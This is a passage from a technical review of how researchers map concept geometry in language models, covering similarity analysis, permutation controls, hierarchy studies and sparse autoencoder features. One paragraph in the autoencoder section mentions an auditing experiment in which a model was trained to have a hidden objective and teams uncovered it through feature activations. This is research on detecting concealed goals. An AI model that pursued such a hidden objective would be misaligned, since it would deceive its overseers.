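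Such disagreements also occur with real models. Holmström and colleagues tested how well measures of shared representation between languages track a model's performance on tasks in other languages after fine-tuning on the same tasks in English. A measure based on how often a token's five nearest neighbours come from other languages had a correlation of 0.90 with performance. The correlation was only 0.14 for centred kernel alignment (CKA), which like RSA compares whole tables of similarities. This doesn't show that local measures are better in general, because the 21 models came from five families and the neighbour measure resembles the task more closely. Claims about which concepts are close should be tested with neighbour overlap, and claims about the overall arrangement with RSA.

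### What flat pictures distort

Most published maps are flat pictures, which usually cannot preserve all the distances between concepts. For example, four concepts that are all the same distance apart cannot be drawn that way on a page. If you put them at the corners of a square, the diagonals are 41 per cent longer than the sides.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which the vectors vary most, and a PCA plot shows the first two. Concepts that differ only in other directions overlap in the plot. In the four-concept example, the first direction holds 87 per cent of the variance and mainly separates truck from the other three. Holmström and colleagues found a more extreme case in some layers of Qwen3 and other models, where two directions held 98 per cent of the variance but a probe restricted to them identified a token's language no better than chance.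 Probes using the remaining directions were right 96 to 99 per cent of the time. A PCA plot of those layers would have wrongly suggested that the vectors did not encode the language.

Multidimensional scaling instead places the points so that distances on the page match the original distances as closely as possible. This spreads the error over the whole picture, and the reader can't see which distances are wrong. *Examining Similarity Structure*, a review of multidimensional scaling in brain imaging, treats it as a tool for exploration and RSA as a way to test hypotheses.

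A third method, t-SNE, is designed to keep each point's close neighbours close and gives little weight to long distances. The sizes of clusters and the gaps between them therefore mean little. The picture also changes with the random starting positions and with a setting called perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours counted for each point. At some settings, even random data form clumps.

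A picture therefore needs a measure of how much it distorts. For PCA this is usually the share of variance shown, and for multidimensional scaling it is "stress", the mismatch between distances on the page and the original ones. For t-SNE, it can be how many of each concept's nearest neighbours remain its neighbours in the picture. A good score isn't enough, as the 98 per cent in Qwen3 shows, so any claim about the map also needs a test on the full vectors.

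### Controls

A permutation test shows whether two maps agree more than chance would produce. The researcher shuffles the concept labels in one map, recalculates the score, and repeats this many times. It is important to shuffle whole concepts and not individual pairs, because all the pairs involving "dog" depend on the same vector. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, give the formula for K shuffles:

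p = (1 + number of shuffles scoring at least as high as the real pairing) / (K + 1)

Four concepts have only 24 possible orders, so one can try them all. Only the real order and the one that swaps dog and cat reach the example's correlation of 0.77. That gives p = 2/24, or 0.083, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. A correlation of 0.77 can be weak evidence when there are so few concepts.

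Permutation tests also show the score expected by chance, which isn't always zero. Gröger and colleagues prove that unrelated maps have an average neighbour overlap of k/(n − 1), which is 0.10 when comparing each concept's ten nearest neighbours in a set of 101 concepts. For CKA, the chance score rises as the number of dimensions grows relative to the number of concepts. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) found that shuffling real brain data barely changed the ordinary CKA score.

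Searching for the best layer inflates scores further, because the highest of many chance scores is likely to be high. Gröger and colleagues therefore repeat the whole search for every shuffle, using the same shuffled order for all layers. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, this correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The corresponding correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85.

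Even a map that only separates animals from vehicles can pass a permutation test. Shuffling labels only within each category tests whether the two maps also agree on finer distinctions. Claims about hierarchy need a further test with random concepts.

Simple word vectors, such as those from word2vec, provide a harder baseline. If they match the ratings as well as the language model's map does, the result shows nothing specific to the language model. A partial correlation estimates what the model's map adds:

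partial correlation = (a − bc) / √((1 − b²)(1 − c²))

Here a is the correlation between the model's map and the ratings, b is the one between the word vectors and the ratings, and c is the one between the model's map and the word vectors. If a is 0.5, b is 0.4 and c is 0.6, the partial correlation is 0.35.

Repeating the extraction with different sentences shows how stable the map is. If two such maps correlate at 0.6 and differ only by random noise, we should expect either one to correlate with a perfect reference map at no more than √0.6, or about 0.77. When the repeats use different kinds of prompt, though, some of the differences may be real, as Hu and colleagues' displacements suggest.

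Researchers who try several layers, distance measures or corrections should choose among them using some concepts and report the score on others. They have to hold out whole concepts, because held-out pairs would still contain vectors used to make the choice. New concepts from the same categories are an easy test. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) reports that changing the source of the inputs can change similarity scores significantly, so researchers should also hold out an entire category.

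*Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) describes model recovery, a way to check the whole procedure. The researcher generates artificial data from each candidate map and sees whether the analysis identifies the map that produced the data.

### Known faults of RSA

Two maps can pass these controls and still agree for the wrong reason. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, trained one network to classify ordinary photographs and another to classify the same photographs with one added pixel, whose position indicated the category. The second network learned to rely on the pixel, and its accuracy was close to chance without the pixel.

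The researchers had placed the pixels so that categories close together in the first network also had pixels close together. When the test images contained the pixels, the RSA score between the two networks was about as high as between two normally trained networks. With other placements, or without the pixels, it was much lower. They got a similar result when they compared networks with recordings from monkeys' brains. Two systems can therefore have a high RSA score while using quite different features, provided the features vary together in the test items.

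Lists of concepts can easily have this problem. Animals and tools may differ in word frequency, spelling and typical sentence position as well as in meaning, and any of these differences could make two maps agree. It helps to choose words that match on these properties, and to include pairs from the same category that differ in one of them, such as a rare animal and a common one.

Similar inputs can also give high similarity scores to random networks, which have learned nothing. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) points out this problem and proposes a correction for the similarity of the inputs. An untrained copy of the language model is therefore a useful control. Even in trained networks, features that are easy to learn can dominate the score, according to *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position,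 and more* (2024).

A low score can also be misleading. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) describes four artificial neurons that encode a direction on a circle. Each neuron responds most strongly to one direction, and these preferred directions are 90 degrees apart. Rotating all four preferred directions by the same angle φ loses no information, because an adjusted linear readout can still recover every direction exactly. But the similarity of the responses to north and east is sin φ × cos φ, which is 0 when φ is 0 and 0.5 when φ is 45 degrees. These two versions therefore have different similarity tables, even though they are equally good for any task that treats all directions alike.

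## Mapping categories, hierarchies and ordered scales

Distance is the same in both directions, so a table of distances can show that "dog" is near "animal" but not which is the broader category. Researchers map such relations by looking at the directions and shapes among the vectors.

### Concepts as directions

Much of this work starts from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model encodes a concept as a direction in its vector space. Word2vec's "King" minus "Man" plus "Woman" example fits this hypothesis, since one direction seems to represent the difference between male and female. According to *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026), the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates two claims that people often conflate: that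 a model represents features linearly, and that a linear readout can recover them.

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) gives a precise analysis of the model's last step, where a token's score is the dot product of the final hidden state and the token's output vector. As in Steck and colleagues' recommender models, the scores don't determine the angles between vectors. Multiplying every output vector by an invertible matrix A, and every final state by the transposed inverse of A, can change the angles but leaves every score the same.

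Park and colleagues therefore choose A so that "causally separable" concepts are at right angles. These are concepts that can vary independently, such as the language of a word and the sex of the person it refers to. They call the dot product after this transformation the causal inner product. In practice, they estimate it by whitening the output vectors over the whole vocabulary. g(y) is the whitened output vector of token y.

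In this space, a vector represents "animal" if adding it to the final state makes animal words more likely and changes nothing else. In particular, it must not change the odds of "dog" against "robin". Adding a vector v multiplies those odds by exp(v · (g(dog) − g(robin))), so they stay the same only if v has the same dot product with g(dog) and g(robin). Every animal word therefore has the same dot product with the animal vector, and with a suitable choice of origin, every other word has a dot product of 0.

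A small example satisfies these conditions:

| Word | Whitened vector | Dot product with animal (1, 0, 0) | With mammal (1, 1, 0) | With bird (1, −1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| cat | (1, 1, −1) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| robin | (1, −1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| oak | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The theory predicts a right angle between a category and whatever distinguishes one of its subcategories:

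parent · (child − parent) = 0

In the example, mammal − animal is (0, 1, 0), which is perpendicular to animal. Mammal itself is not perpendicular to animal, since their cosine is 0.71. The theory also predicts that animal is perpendicular to the difference between mammal and bird.

A set of alternative categories forms a polytope, a flat-sided shape with one category vector at each corner. Four categories, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, form a tetrahedron. Park and colleagues reported that the output vectors of Gemma and Llama 3 fit these predictions for more than 900 WordNet concepts.

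*Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) explains that a right angle between two concepts' directions means that a component along one doesn't change a reading taken along the other. Even when the right angle is real, the concepts may be logically related, correlated in the data or causally connected inside the model.

### Right angles from nonsense

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, which expands an earlier LessWrong post, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues challenged Park and colleagues' results. They ran the original code on two new sets of categories, one made up of emotions and the other of five meaningless categories with about a hundred random words each.

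The meaningless categories also produced right angles and polytopes. Words for joy had values scattered around zero on the sadness axis, although one might expect opposites to be negative. Golechha and colleagues then replaced Gemma's output vectors with random, untrained ones, and the animal categories still formed the same kind of geometry.

Their explanation begins with a vocabulary of six tokens, the letters a to f, in a space of six dimensions. Whitening puts the six vectors at equal distances from one another, and with a suitable origin they are all perpendicular. Give each a length of 1. Now declare that a, b and c are "bleggs", and that a is a special kind of blegg called a "lant". The lant vector is a, and the blegg vector is the average (a + b + c)/3. The dot product of blegg with lant is 1/3, and the dot product of blegg with itself is also 1/3. Therefore blegg · (lant − blegg)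 = 0, as the theory predicts for a real hierarchy. (Golechha and colleagues add the three vectors instead of averaging them, but this relation needs the average, which is also what Park and colleagues' scaling gives.)

Gemma has far more tokens than its 2,048 dimensions, so whitening cannot make all the token vectors exactly perpendicular. But in n dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√n. The standard deviation is 0.58 in three dimensions and 0.022 in 2,048, where about 95 per cent of random pairs are within 2.5 degrees of a right angle. Random vectors also easily form polytopes. Four of them almost always form a tetrahedron, and in 2,048 dimensions a fifth almost never falls inside it.

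Park replied on LessWrong, agreed that the first version had too few baselines, and described the controls in a revised version. With randomly chosen parents, the cosines were no longer near zero, so high dimension alone does not explain the result. Another control shuffled the output vectors among the words, which turned each category into a random set but kept the small sets inside the large ones. This still gave right angles, which confirms part of the critique, because right angles can come from using the same words to estimate both parent and child.

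The most informative control therefore estimated the parent and child from separate words. In the six-letter example, estimating blegg from only b and c lowers the cosine between blegg and lant − blegg from 0 to −0.58. With separate words, the shuffled vectors in Gemma were no longer at right angles either, but the real ones still were. Park also estimated a vector for joy from the critics' word list. Its cosine with sadness was 0.22, about ten times the typical value for random directions, so joy and sadness are mildly similar in this space rather than opposite.

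The revision answers the objection about hierarchies fairly well. The polytopes remain weak evidence because random categories form them too. Park defended them by arguing that words should gather at the corners of a real polytope, but the words are somewhat spread out. Near-zero values also need care in other studies that use the causal inner product. For example, *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) takes them as a sign that concepts are approximately separable. Supporting that reading requires knowing how often random concepts give values equally close to zero.

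### Concept lattices

We can also define a category by its attributes, as in "birds have feathers and lay eggs". *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) takes this approach from formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics that starts with a table of objects and their yes-or-no attributes. A concept is a set of objects together with all the attributes they share, provided no other object has all of those attributes. Concepts form a lattice, which means that any two have a "meet", the largest concept contained in both, and a "join", the smallest concept that contains both.

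Xiong derives a yes-or-no table of objects and attributes from a model by giving each attribute a direction d and a threshold t. An object with vector v has the attribute if v · d ≥ t. Xiong proves that this table produces a lattice, but so does every yes-or-no table, even one filled in at random. The evidence therefore has to come from how well the model's lattice matches known categories.

Xiong tested this with Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B on WordNet's animals, plants, foods, events and types of cognition. GPT-4o proposed the attributes and filled in the reference table. The objects' vectors were last-layer hidden states, averaged over tokens and synonyms. For each attribute, Xiong used a standard statistical method to find the direction that best separated objects with the attribute from those without it.

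To decide whether A is a kind of B, Xiong compared their average projections π on the attribute directions:

inclusion of A in B = Σ w(m) s(m) / Σ w(m)

The sums run over all attributes m. The weight w(m) = log(1 + exp(π_B(m))) increases with how strongly B has attribute m, and s(m) = 1/(1 + exp(−π_A(m))) increases with how strongly A has it. A therefore scores highly if it has the attributes typical of B.

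The table gives F1 scores, which penalise both missed and false answers and reach 100 for a perfect result. Each range covers three models and five domains.

| Task | Fitted directions | Averages | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which objects have which attributes | 69.7–83.2 | 50.1–68.4 | 45.0–50.1 |
| Which concepts are kinds of which | 57.1–77.1 | 50.6–66.7 | 33.3–50.6 |

The fitted directions beat the averages in every case except the hierarchy of plants in Mistral, where the averages scored 60.5 and the fitted directions 57.1.

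These baselines address only part of Golechha and colleagues' critique. They show that arbitrary directions do not recover real attributes, but they do not test whether the procedure would do equally well with meaningless categories. A control for this would assign attributes to objects at random, fit a direction to each attribute, and score the directions on new objects. Xiong's main text describes no such control.

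The examples of meets are also unconvincing. For "horse" and "zebra", the top candidates are "horse", "pony" and "stallion", none of which is a zebra. For "dog" and "wolf", they are "dog", "hound" and "puppy". The method seems to find words similar to one of the inputs rather than words for things that belong to both categories.

### Hierarchies in hidden states

Park and colleagues' method works only for single tokens and only on output vectors. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) examined hidden states in four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their hierarchies covered places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics, including multi-token names such as "Babe Ruth". They kept only items for which a model chose the correct parent in a multiple-choice question.

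Their method, linear hierarchical encoding, approximates part of the model's own computation. In a prompt such as "Tokyo is part of", the model has to get from Tokyo to Japan, and the researchers describe this step with a linear map:

parent's state at a later layer ≈ W × child's state at an earlier layer + b

The matrix W records how a small change to each entry of the child's state changes each entry of the parent's state, averaged over many examples. Running the map backwards from each parent gives a direction in the space of the children's states. The predicted parent of Tokyo is the one whose direction has the largest dot product with Tokyo's state.

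The researchers tested the maps on branches they had not used for fitting. For places, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa. The four models' accuracy was between 0.74 and 0.84, but it fell to between 0.007 and 0.018 when the researchers shuffled the parents within each level at test time.

They also edited the hidden states. At "Paris", for example, they subtracted the direction for France, added the one for Germany, and checked whether the model gave Germany a higher probability than France. In Llama 3.1 8B, these edits succeeded 56 per cent of the time, compared with 0.14 per cent for random directions of the same length. Directions from an ordinary linear classifier succeeded 35 per cent of the time, and directions from simple averages 16 per cent.

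This study addresses the critique better than Xiong's does. It doesn't treat right angles as evidence, and a meaningless hierarchy fitted to European places would not help with Asian ones. But the researchers shuffled the parents only at test time and did not fit the maps to a made-up hierarchy, which leaves a gap.

Interventions sometimes failed even when the hierarchy could be read from a model's representations. For organisms, Qwen3 14B had an accuracy of 0.80, but interventions succeeded only 12 per cent of the time. For research topics, they succeeded only 12 to 19 per cent of the time across all four models.

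The directions that changed answers also differed between domains. In Llama 3.1 8B, using a single map for all domains and levels reduced accuracy only from 0.75 to 0.66, but reduced successful interventions from 56 to 36 per cent. Maps fitted to one domain could often identify parents in another, but were much worse at changing the answers there. Within a domain, both measures peaked when the researchers kept 150 to 250 dimensions of the inverted map, so the useful information occupied a fairly small subspace. A model therefore seems to have several subspaces for hierarchies rather than one general "is a kind of" direction.

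Sakata and colleagues argue that these subspaces nevertheless have similar internal shapes. They linked the points in each set of vectors at growing distances and compared the clusters and loops that appeared. The average difference was 1.88 between two hierarchies and 4.87 between a hierarchy and a baseline. But the baselines were random vectors and ordinary texts rather than meaningless hierarchies, so the similarity may come partly from how the method constructs its directions.

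The last experiment changed only an item's direct parent, then tested whether its higher ancestors changed too. Changing the parent of Tiberias from Israel to Morocco also changed the city's region to Northern Africa and its continent to Africa. Across places in Llama 3.1 8B, edits that should have changed all three levels succeeded 30 per cent of the time for the direct parent, 56 per cent for the next level and 63 per cent for the highest. Some edits must therefore have changed the continent but not the country. This would be odd if the change passed up the hierarchy one step at a time, so the edit may mostly change information about the general region.

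### Months, years and places

Some concepts have an order instead of a hierarchy. Researchers have found that models' vectors for the months lie roughly on a circle and those for years along a curve. The vectors for places form a curved sheet, from which a linear probe can recover latitude and longitude.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace all three shapes to how often words appear near each other. They use this measure for two words i and j:

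M(i, j) = (P(i, j) − P(i) P(j)) / (½ (P(i, j) + P(i) P(j)))

P(i, j) is the probability of finding words i and j near each other, and P(i) P(j) is what that probability would be if they were independent. M is 0 if the words occur together as often as expected by chance, and 1 if they do so three times as often. Earlier work had shown that models like word2vec learn vectors whose dot products approximate M.

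The proof assumes that M depends only on how far apart two words are on the scale, so January and March should have the same value as June and August. This property, called translation symmetry, roughly holds for months and years in Wikipedia.

An example with the four seasons shows how a circle follows. Suppose M is 1 for a season with itself, 0.4 for neighbouring seasons and 0.1 for opposite ones. Once we subtract the average, the vectors can vary in three independent ways:

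- winter against summer, with a weight of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9;
- spring against autumn, also with a weight of 0.9;
- winter and summer against spring and autumn, with a weight of 1 − 2 × 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.3.

The weights are eigenvalues of the table of M, and they determine how far the vectors spread in each direction. A PCA plot shows the first two directions, so winter is at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1), up to a common scale. These points lie on a circle in seasonal order, although the only inputs were three numbers about which words occur together. In the remaining direction, winter and summer are slightly above the plane of the plot, and spring and autumn are below it.

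The same happens with twelve months, except that the directions are now waves around the year. The slowest pair, a sine and a cosine that each complete one cycle per year, produces the circle. Faster waves add ripples. If M falls exponentially with distance, the size of the nth wave for many evenly spaced words on a circular scale is proportional to

√(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²))

where σ sets how slowly M falls, with the whole scale having a length of 2. When σ is 1, the second wave is about half the size of the first.

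Years do not wrap around, so their waves form an open curve instead of a closed one. For places, the waves run across a surface. The proof requires evenly spaced words, but when Karkada and colleagues calculated the waves numerically for the 48 contiguous US states, the main waves again varied slowly across the map. The researchers found similar patterns in word embeddings, text-embedding models and language models.

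Slow waves also explain why linear probes can read dates and coordinates. A probe can add several waves to approximate a straight scale, and each faster wave improves the fit. For a large number of words, the proven upper bound on the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/r for a line, such as years, and 1/√r for a surface, such as places, where r is the number of directions the probe uses. Halving the bound therefore takes about twice as many directions for years and four times as many for places.

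The circle of months does not depend on sentences that mention two months. Karkada and colleagues removed the month–month entries from Wikipedia's table of M, and 1,000-dimensional embeddings still formed a circle with the months in the right order. Other words supply the missing information, because "ski" occurs more often near "December" and "beach" near "August". A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

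### Hierarchies from the same statistics

Nava and Wyart (2026) apply the same reasoning to hierarchies in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*. They find that M falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between two words in WordNet. For organisms, the fitted curve is 1.967 × exp(−1.235 × steps).

In a hierarchy containing "bird", "fish", "flower" and "tree", bird and fish are two steps apart, as are flower and tree, while an animal and a plant are four steps apart. The curve gives 1.967 for a word with itself, 0.166 for two steps and 0.014 for four. The contrast between animals and plants has a weight of 1.967 + 0.166 − 2 × 0.014 = 2.11, and the contrasts within each group have a weight of 1.967 − 0.166 = 1.80. The broad division has the larger weight, so it comes before the finer ones. Nava and Wyart prove that this order holds for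 regular binary trees in general. Both word2vec-style embeddings and the output vectors of Gemma 2B matched this pattern much better than shuffled words did.

Nava and Wyart then repeated Park and colleagues' test of parent · (child − parent) on vectors calculated from the fitted curve alone. The angles were again close to 90 degrees, while those with shuffled parents were clearly different. So even the right angles that survived the revised controls do not require a mechanism for handling hierarchies. We should expect them if related words occur together more often and the model's vectors reflect this. Nava and Wyart conclude that such organisation "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it".

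Both proofs concern word2vec-style embeddings, and nobody has yet extended them to the training of transformers. These embeddings contain the circle of months even though they have no layers that could compute which month comes five months after November. Finding the circle in a language model is therefore weak evidence that the model reasons with it, and showing that it does requires an intervention.

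Differences between a language model's map and one built from word counts are more informative. For example, Karkada and colleagues leave "May", which is also a verb, out of their plot of the months' word embeddings. But when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the circle formed by the months in a language model improves from layer to layer. A table of word counts is the same for every prompt, so it cannot explain that improvement.

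## Mapping features found by sparse autoencoders

Most of the maps described so far start from a list of concepts that a researcher chose, so they cannot reveal concepts the researcher left out. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that produces the list instead. Researchers train it, without labels, on many hidden states from a language model. It learns a large set of units, called features, and approximates each hidden state with a few of them.

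### How an SAE splits a hidden state

The method rests on the superposition hypothesis. As Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues explain in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), this is the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction. The directions cannot all be perpendicular, but they interfere little if only a few concepts are active at once. A hidden state is then a weighted sum of a few directions, which an SAE tries to recover:

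z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m)

The first line is the encoder, which turns the hidden state h into m activations, one for each feature. ReLU replaces negative values with 0. The second line is the decoder, which rebuilds the hidden state from the activations. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. The loss adds the reconstruction error to a penalty on the activations, and λ sets the balance between them. An SAE usually has many more features than the hidden state has dimensions. For example, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 features on Gemma 2 2B, whose hidden states have 2,304 dimensions.

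Suppose hidden states had three numbers, both b vectors were zero, and an SAE had these four features:

- animal (1, 0, 0)
- water (0, 1, 0)
- French text (0, 0, 1)
- fish (0.6, 0.8, 0)

At "saumon", the French word for salmon, the hidden state is (3, 4, 2). This equals both 5 × fish + 2 × French text and 3 × animal + 4 × water + 2 × French text. Both reconstructions are exact. If λ is 0.1, the first has a loss of 0.7 and the second 0.9, so training favours the first.

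The animal feature is then inactive on a word for an animal, which is called feature absorption. The sparsity penalty also makes activations slightly too small, since lowering them from 5 and 2 to 4.95 and 1.95 reduces the loss to 0.695. TopK SAEs avoid this shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest activations.

### Labelling and arranging the features

Labeling tens of thousands of features by hand is impractical. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual automatic method. A program collects passages in which a feature is active, and a language model writes a description of what they have in common. To test the description, a language model is given passages with some tokens marked and uses the description to judge whether those tokens activate the feature. A score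 of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Researchers compare the columns of W_dec, usually by cosine similarity, and plot the features in two dimensions with t-SNE or a similar method called UMAP. The plot is sometimes called a feature atlas. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports that two earlier studies made such atlases and found that related features formed neighbourhoods.

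Features can be useful even without an atlas. Li and colleagues mention an experiment in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked separate teams to find it. One team quickly identified the objective by looking at which features were active when prompts led the model to behave in potentially concerning ways, then reading training documents that activated the same features. A concept list written in advance would have helped only if its writers had guessed which concepts to include.

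### Structure at three scales

Li and colleagues studied published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B at three scales, which they nicknamed atoms, brains and galaxies.

At the smallest scale, they looked for "crystals", groups of four features that form a parallelogram or trapezoid. For example, the step from Austria to Vienna might point in the same direction as the step from Switzerland to Bern. They calculated the difference between every pair of features and clustered the results, but found "mostly noise".

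They then examined the model's hidden states in an early layer, using known word pairs. The parallelograms were again poor, partly because the main direction of variation reflected word length, and "Switzerland" is much longer than the other three words. The parallelograms were much better in directions found by linear discriminant analysis, which separates given groups while keeping each group compact.

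In their abstract, Li and colleagues present crystals as part of the structure of SAE features, but this improvement was in hidden states. The method also requires each pair to be labeled with its relation, so some improvement is expected. A stronger test would fit the directions on some pairs and check the parallelograms on others, but the paper doesn't describe one.

The middle scale gave clearer results. The researchers ran 50,000 documents through the model and recorded which of about 16,000 features were active in each block of 256 tokens. One of their measures of how often two features occur together was the phi coefficient:

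φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

Here a is the number of blocks where both features are active, b and c are the numbers where only the first or only the second is active, and d is the number where neither is. If two features are each active in 20 of 100 blocks, φ is 0.69 when they share 15 blocks and 0 when they share 4, the number expected by chance.

They divided the features into groups, or "lobes", using only these values, not the features' directions. With two lobes, one was mostly active on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English lobe split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers.

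They then tested whether features in the same lobe also had similar directions. The match between these lobes and groups based on cosine similarity was 954 standard deviations above its level with shuffled labels. A classifier that predicted a feature's lobe from its direction beat the same classifier on random directions by 74 standard deviations. Lobe and direction are clearly related, but these figures do not show how strongly, because with thousands of features even a weak relation can be many standard deviations from chance.

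The largest scale is the shape of the whole cloud of features. The variance in the cloud's nth widest direction falls roughly as a power of n, whereas a round cloud would have about the same variance in every direction. The exponent was −0.47 at layer 12, −0.24 at layer 0 and −0.25 at layer 24. By these figures, the hundredth direction has about 11 per cent as much variance as the first at layer 12, and roughly a third as much at the other two layers. Li and colleagues suggest that the middle layers may compress information.

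Showing that the cloud isn't round is a fairly weak test, though. The fall was also much steeper for the features than for the hidden states, so the SAE may have produced part of the shape. The researchers don't settle where the shape comes from.

### Different dictionaries and different runs

An SAE's set of features is called its dictionary, and the researcher chooses its size. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, an early summary of this work, compares this choice to a "knob" for resolution, because more features give a finer view.

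A larger dictionary can divide the features of a smaller one, which would be harmless on its own, but it can also change what the existing features cover. In the salmon example, the "animal" feature would be active on fish if the dictionary had no fish feature. Leask and colleagues argued in 2025 that SAE features are not the basic units of a model, because they vary with the size of the dictionary.

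Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, add that finding the best feature for a concept and finding the best label for a feature can give different matches. For example, "animal" might be the best label for a feature that is active on every animal except fish, but a detector based on that feature would miss many animals.

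Features also depend on the random values an SAE starts training with. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 features on the same data from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. They found that 30 per cent of the features were shared across seeds. Anthropic's early summary had described features as largely universal, even between different models.

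In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2's hidden states, with 16,384 features each. They counted each feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a feature whose cosine similarity with it was at least 0.7. On average, features reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. This is a much better result than Paulo and Belrose's, but it comes from an older model and a smaller dictionary.

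The average also hides a split between the many features that reappeared in nearly every run and a smaller group that reappeared in almost none. Relatively few fell in between. Gerasimov and colleagues called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95 per cent of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 per cent.

Unstable features tended to be rarer and to respond to spelling or punctuation. The word "substring" occurred in 39 per cent of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11 per cent for stable features. Removing stable features damaged the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

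As a group, however, unstable features span much the same region of the space in every run, so they are not pure noise. Suppose one run learns the features (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) and (2/3, −1/3, 2/3). The features within each set are perpendicular to one another, and both sets span the same space. But the highest cosine between a feature from one set and a feature from the other is 0.67, so none of the features counts as having reappeared under the 0.7 rule.

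A single run is therefore a poor basis for a map. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new SAE from the features that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed hidden states almost as well as an ordinary SAE.

Even when features are stable, an atlas can split a single concept across several of them. In Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks*, words that rhyme with "-ore" lie along a curve, but the corresponding features have labels such as "Words beginning with 'Hor'". *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that curved structures are split up in a similar way.

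### SAEs on untrained networks

Heap and colleagues tested whether good labels show that a model has learned something. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, replaced the weights with random numbers of similar size, and trained sparse autoencoders on both versions. In the larger models, the labels of the random networks' features often scored about as well as those of the trained networks' features, but in the smallest they scored worse.

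The result makes sense because a random network still gives a word similar vectors each time it appears. An SAE can therefore find a feature that is active on that word, and a language model can describe the feature accurately. When the researchers gave every token a new random embedding each time it appeared, the scores fell to near chance.

The trained and random networks did differ in how many different tokens activated a feature. In the trained networks, features in later layers were less tied to particular tokens, as one would expect if those layers hold more abstract concepts. In the random networks, most features remained tied to one or a few tokens.

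Some of the division between the two lobes in Gemma might also appear without any training of the language model, because code and English use different words. Li and colleagues compared the features with random directions, but they did not test this possibility by training an SAE on a randomised copy of the model.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues first tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. They created 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and added about 20 of them together to make each example. Some directions appeared more often than others, as features do in real text.

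Four types of SAE reconstructed the data fairly well, each accounting for 71 per cent of its variance. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, and the fourth, the TopK SAE, recovered 43 per cent. Almost all the directions they found were common ones. A concept may therefore be missing from an atlas because the SAE failed to find it.

The researchers then trained SAEs on hidden states from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B while restricting part of each SAE to random values. One version froze the decoder's directions at their random starting values, and another froze the encoder's weights. A softer version let the decoder's directions change but required each to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

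| Test | Fully trained SAE | SAE with random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of automatic labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Matching single features to known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The softer version is less random than it sounds, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any perpendicular direction that training pushes it toward. Two random directions usually have a far lower cosine.

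The frozen decoder is the most important case for mapping, because its labels scored well even though all the distances between its features are random. A map made from it could have sensible labels throughout and a meaningless layout, so good labels are no evidence that the distances mean anything.

The distances need separate tests, and ordinary SAEs pass some of them. An SAE with a frozen random decoder would fail Li and colleagues' test of whether a feature's direction predicts its lobe. It would also fail Gerasimov and colleagues' test, because its directions would almost never match those of another run. Each GPT-2 run began with different random directions, so the stable features must come from the data or the model.

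### Neurons, text descriptions and a change of goals

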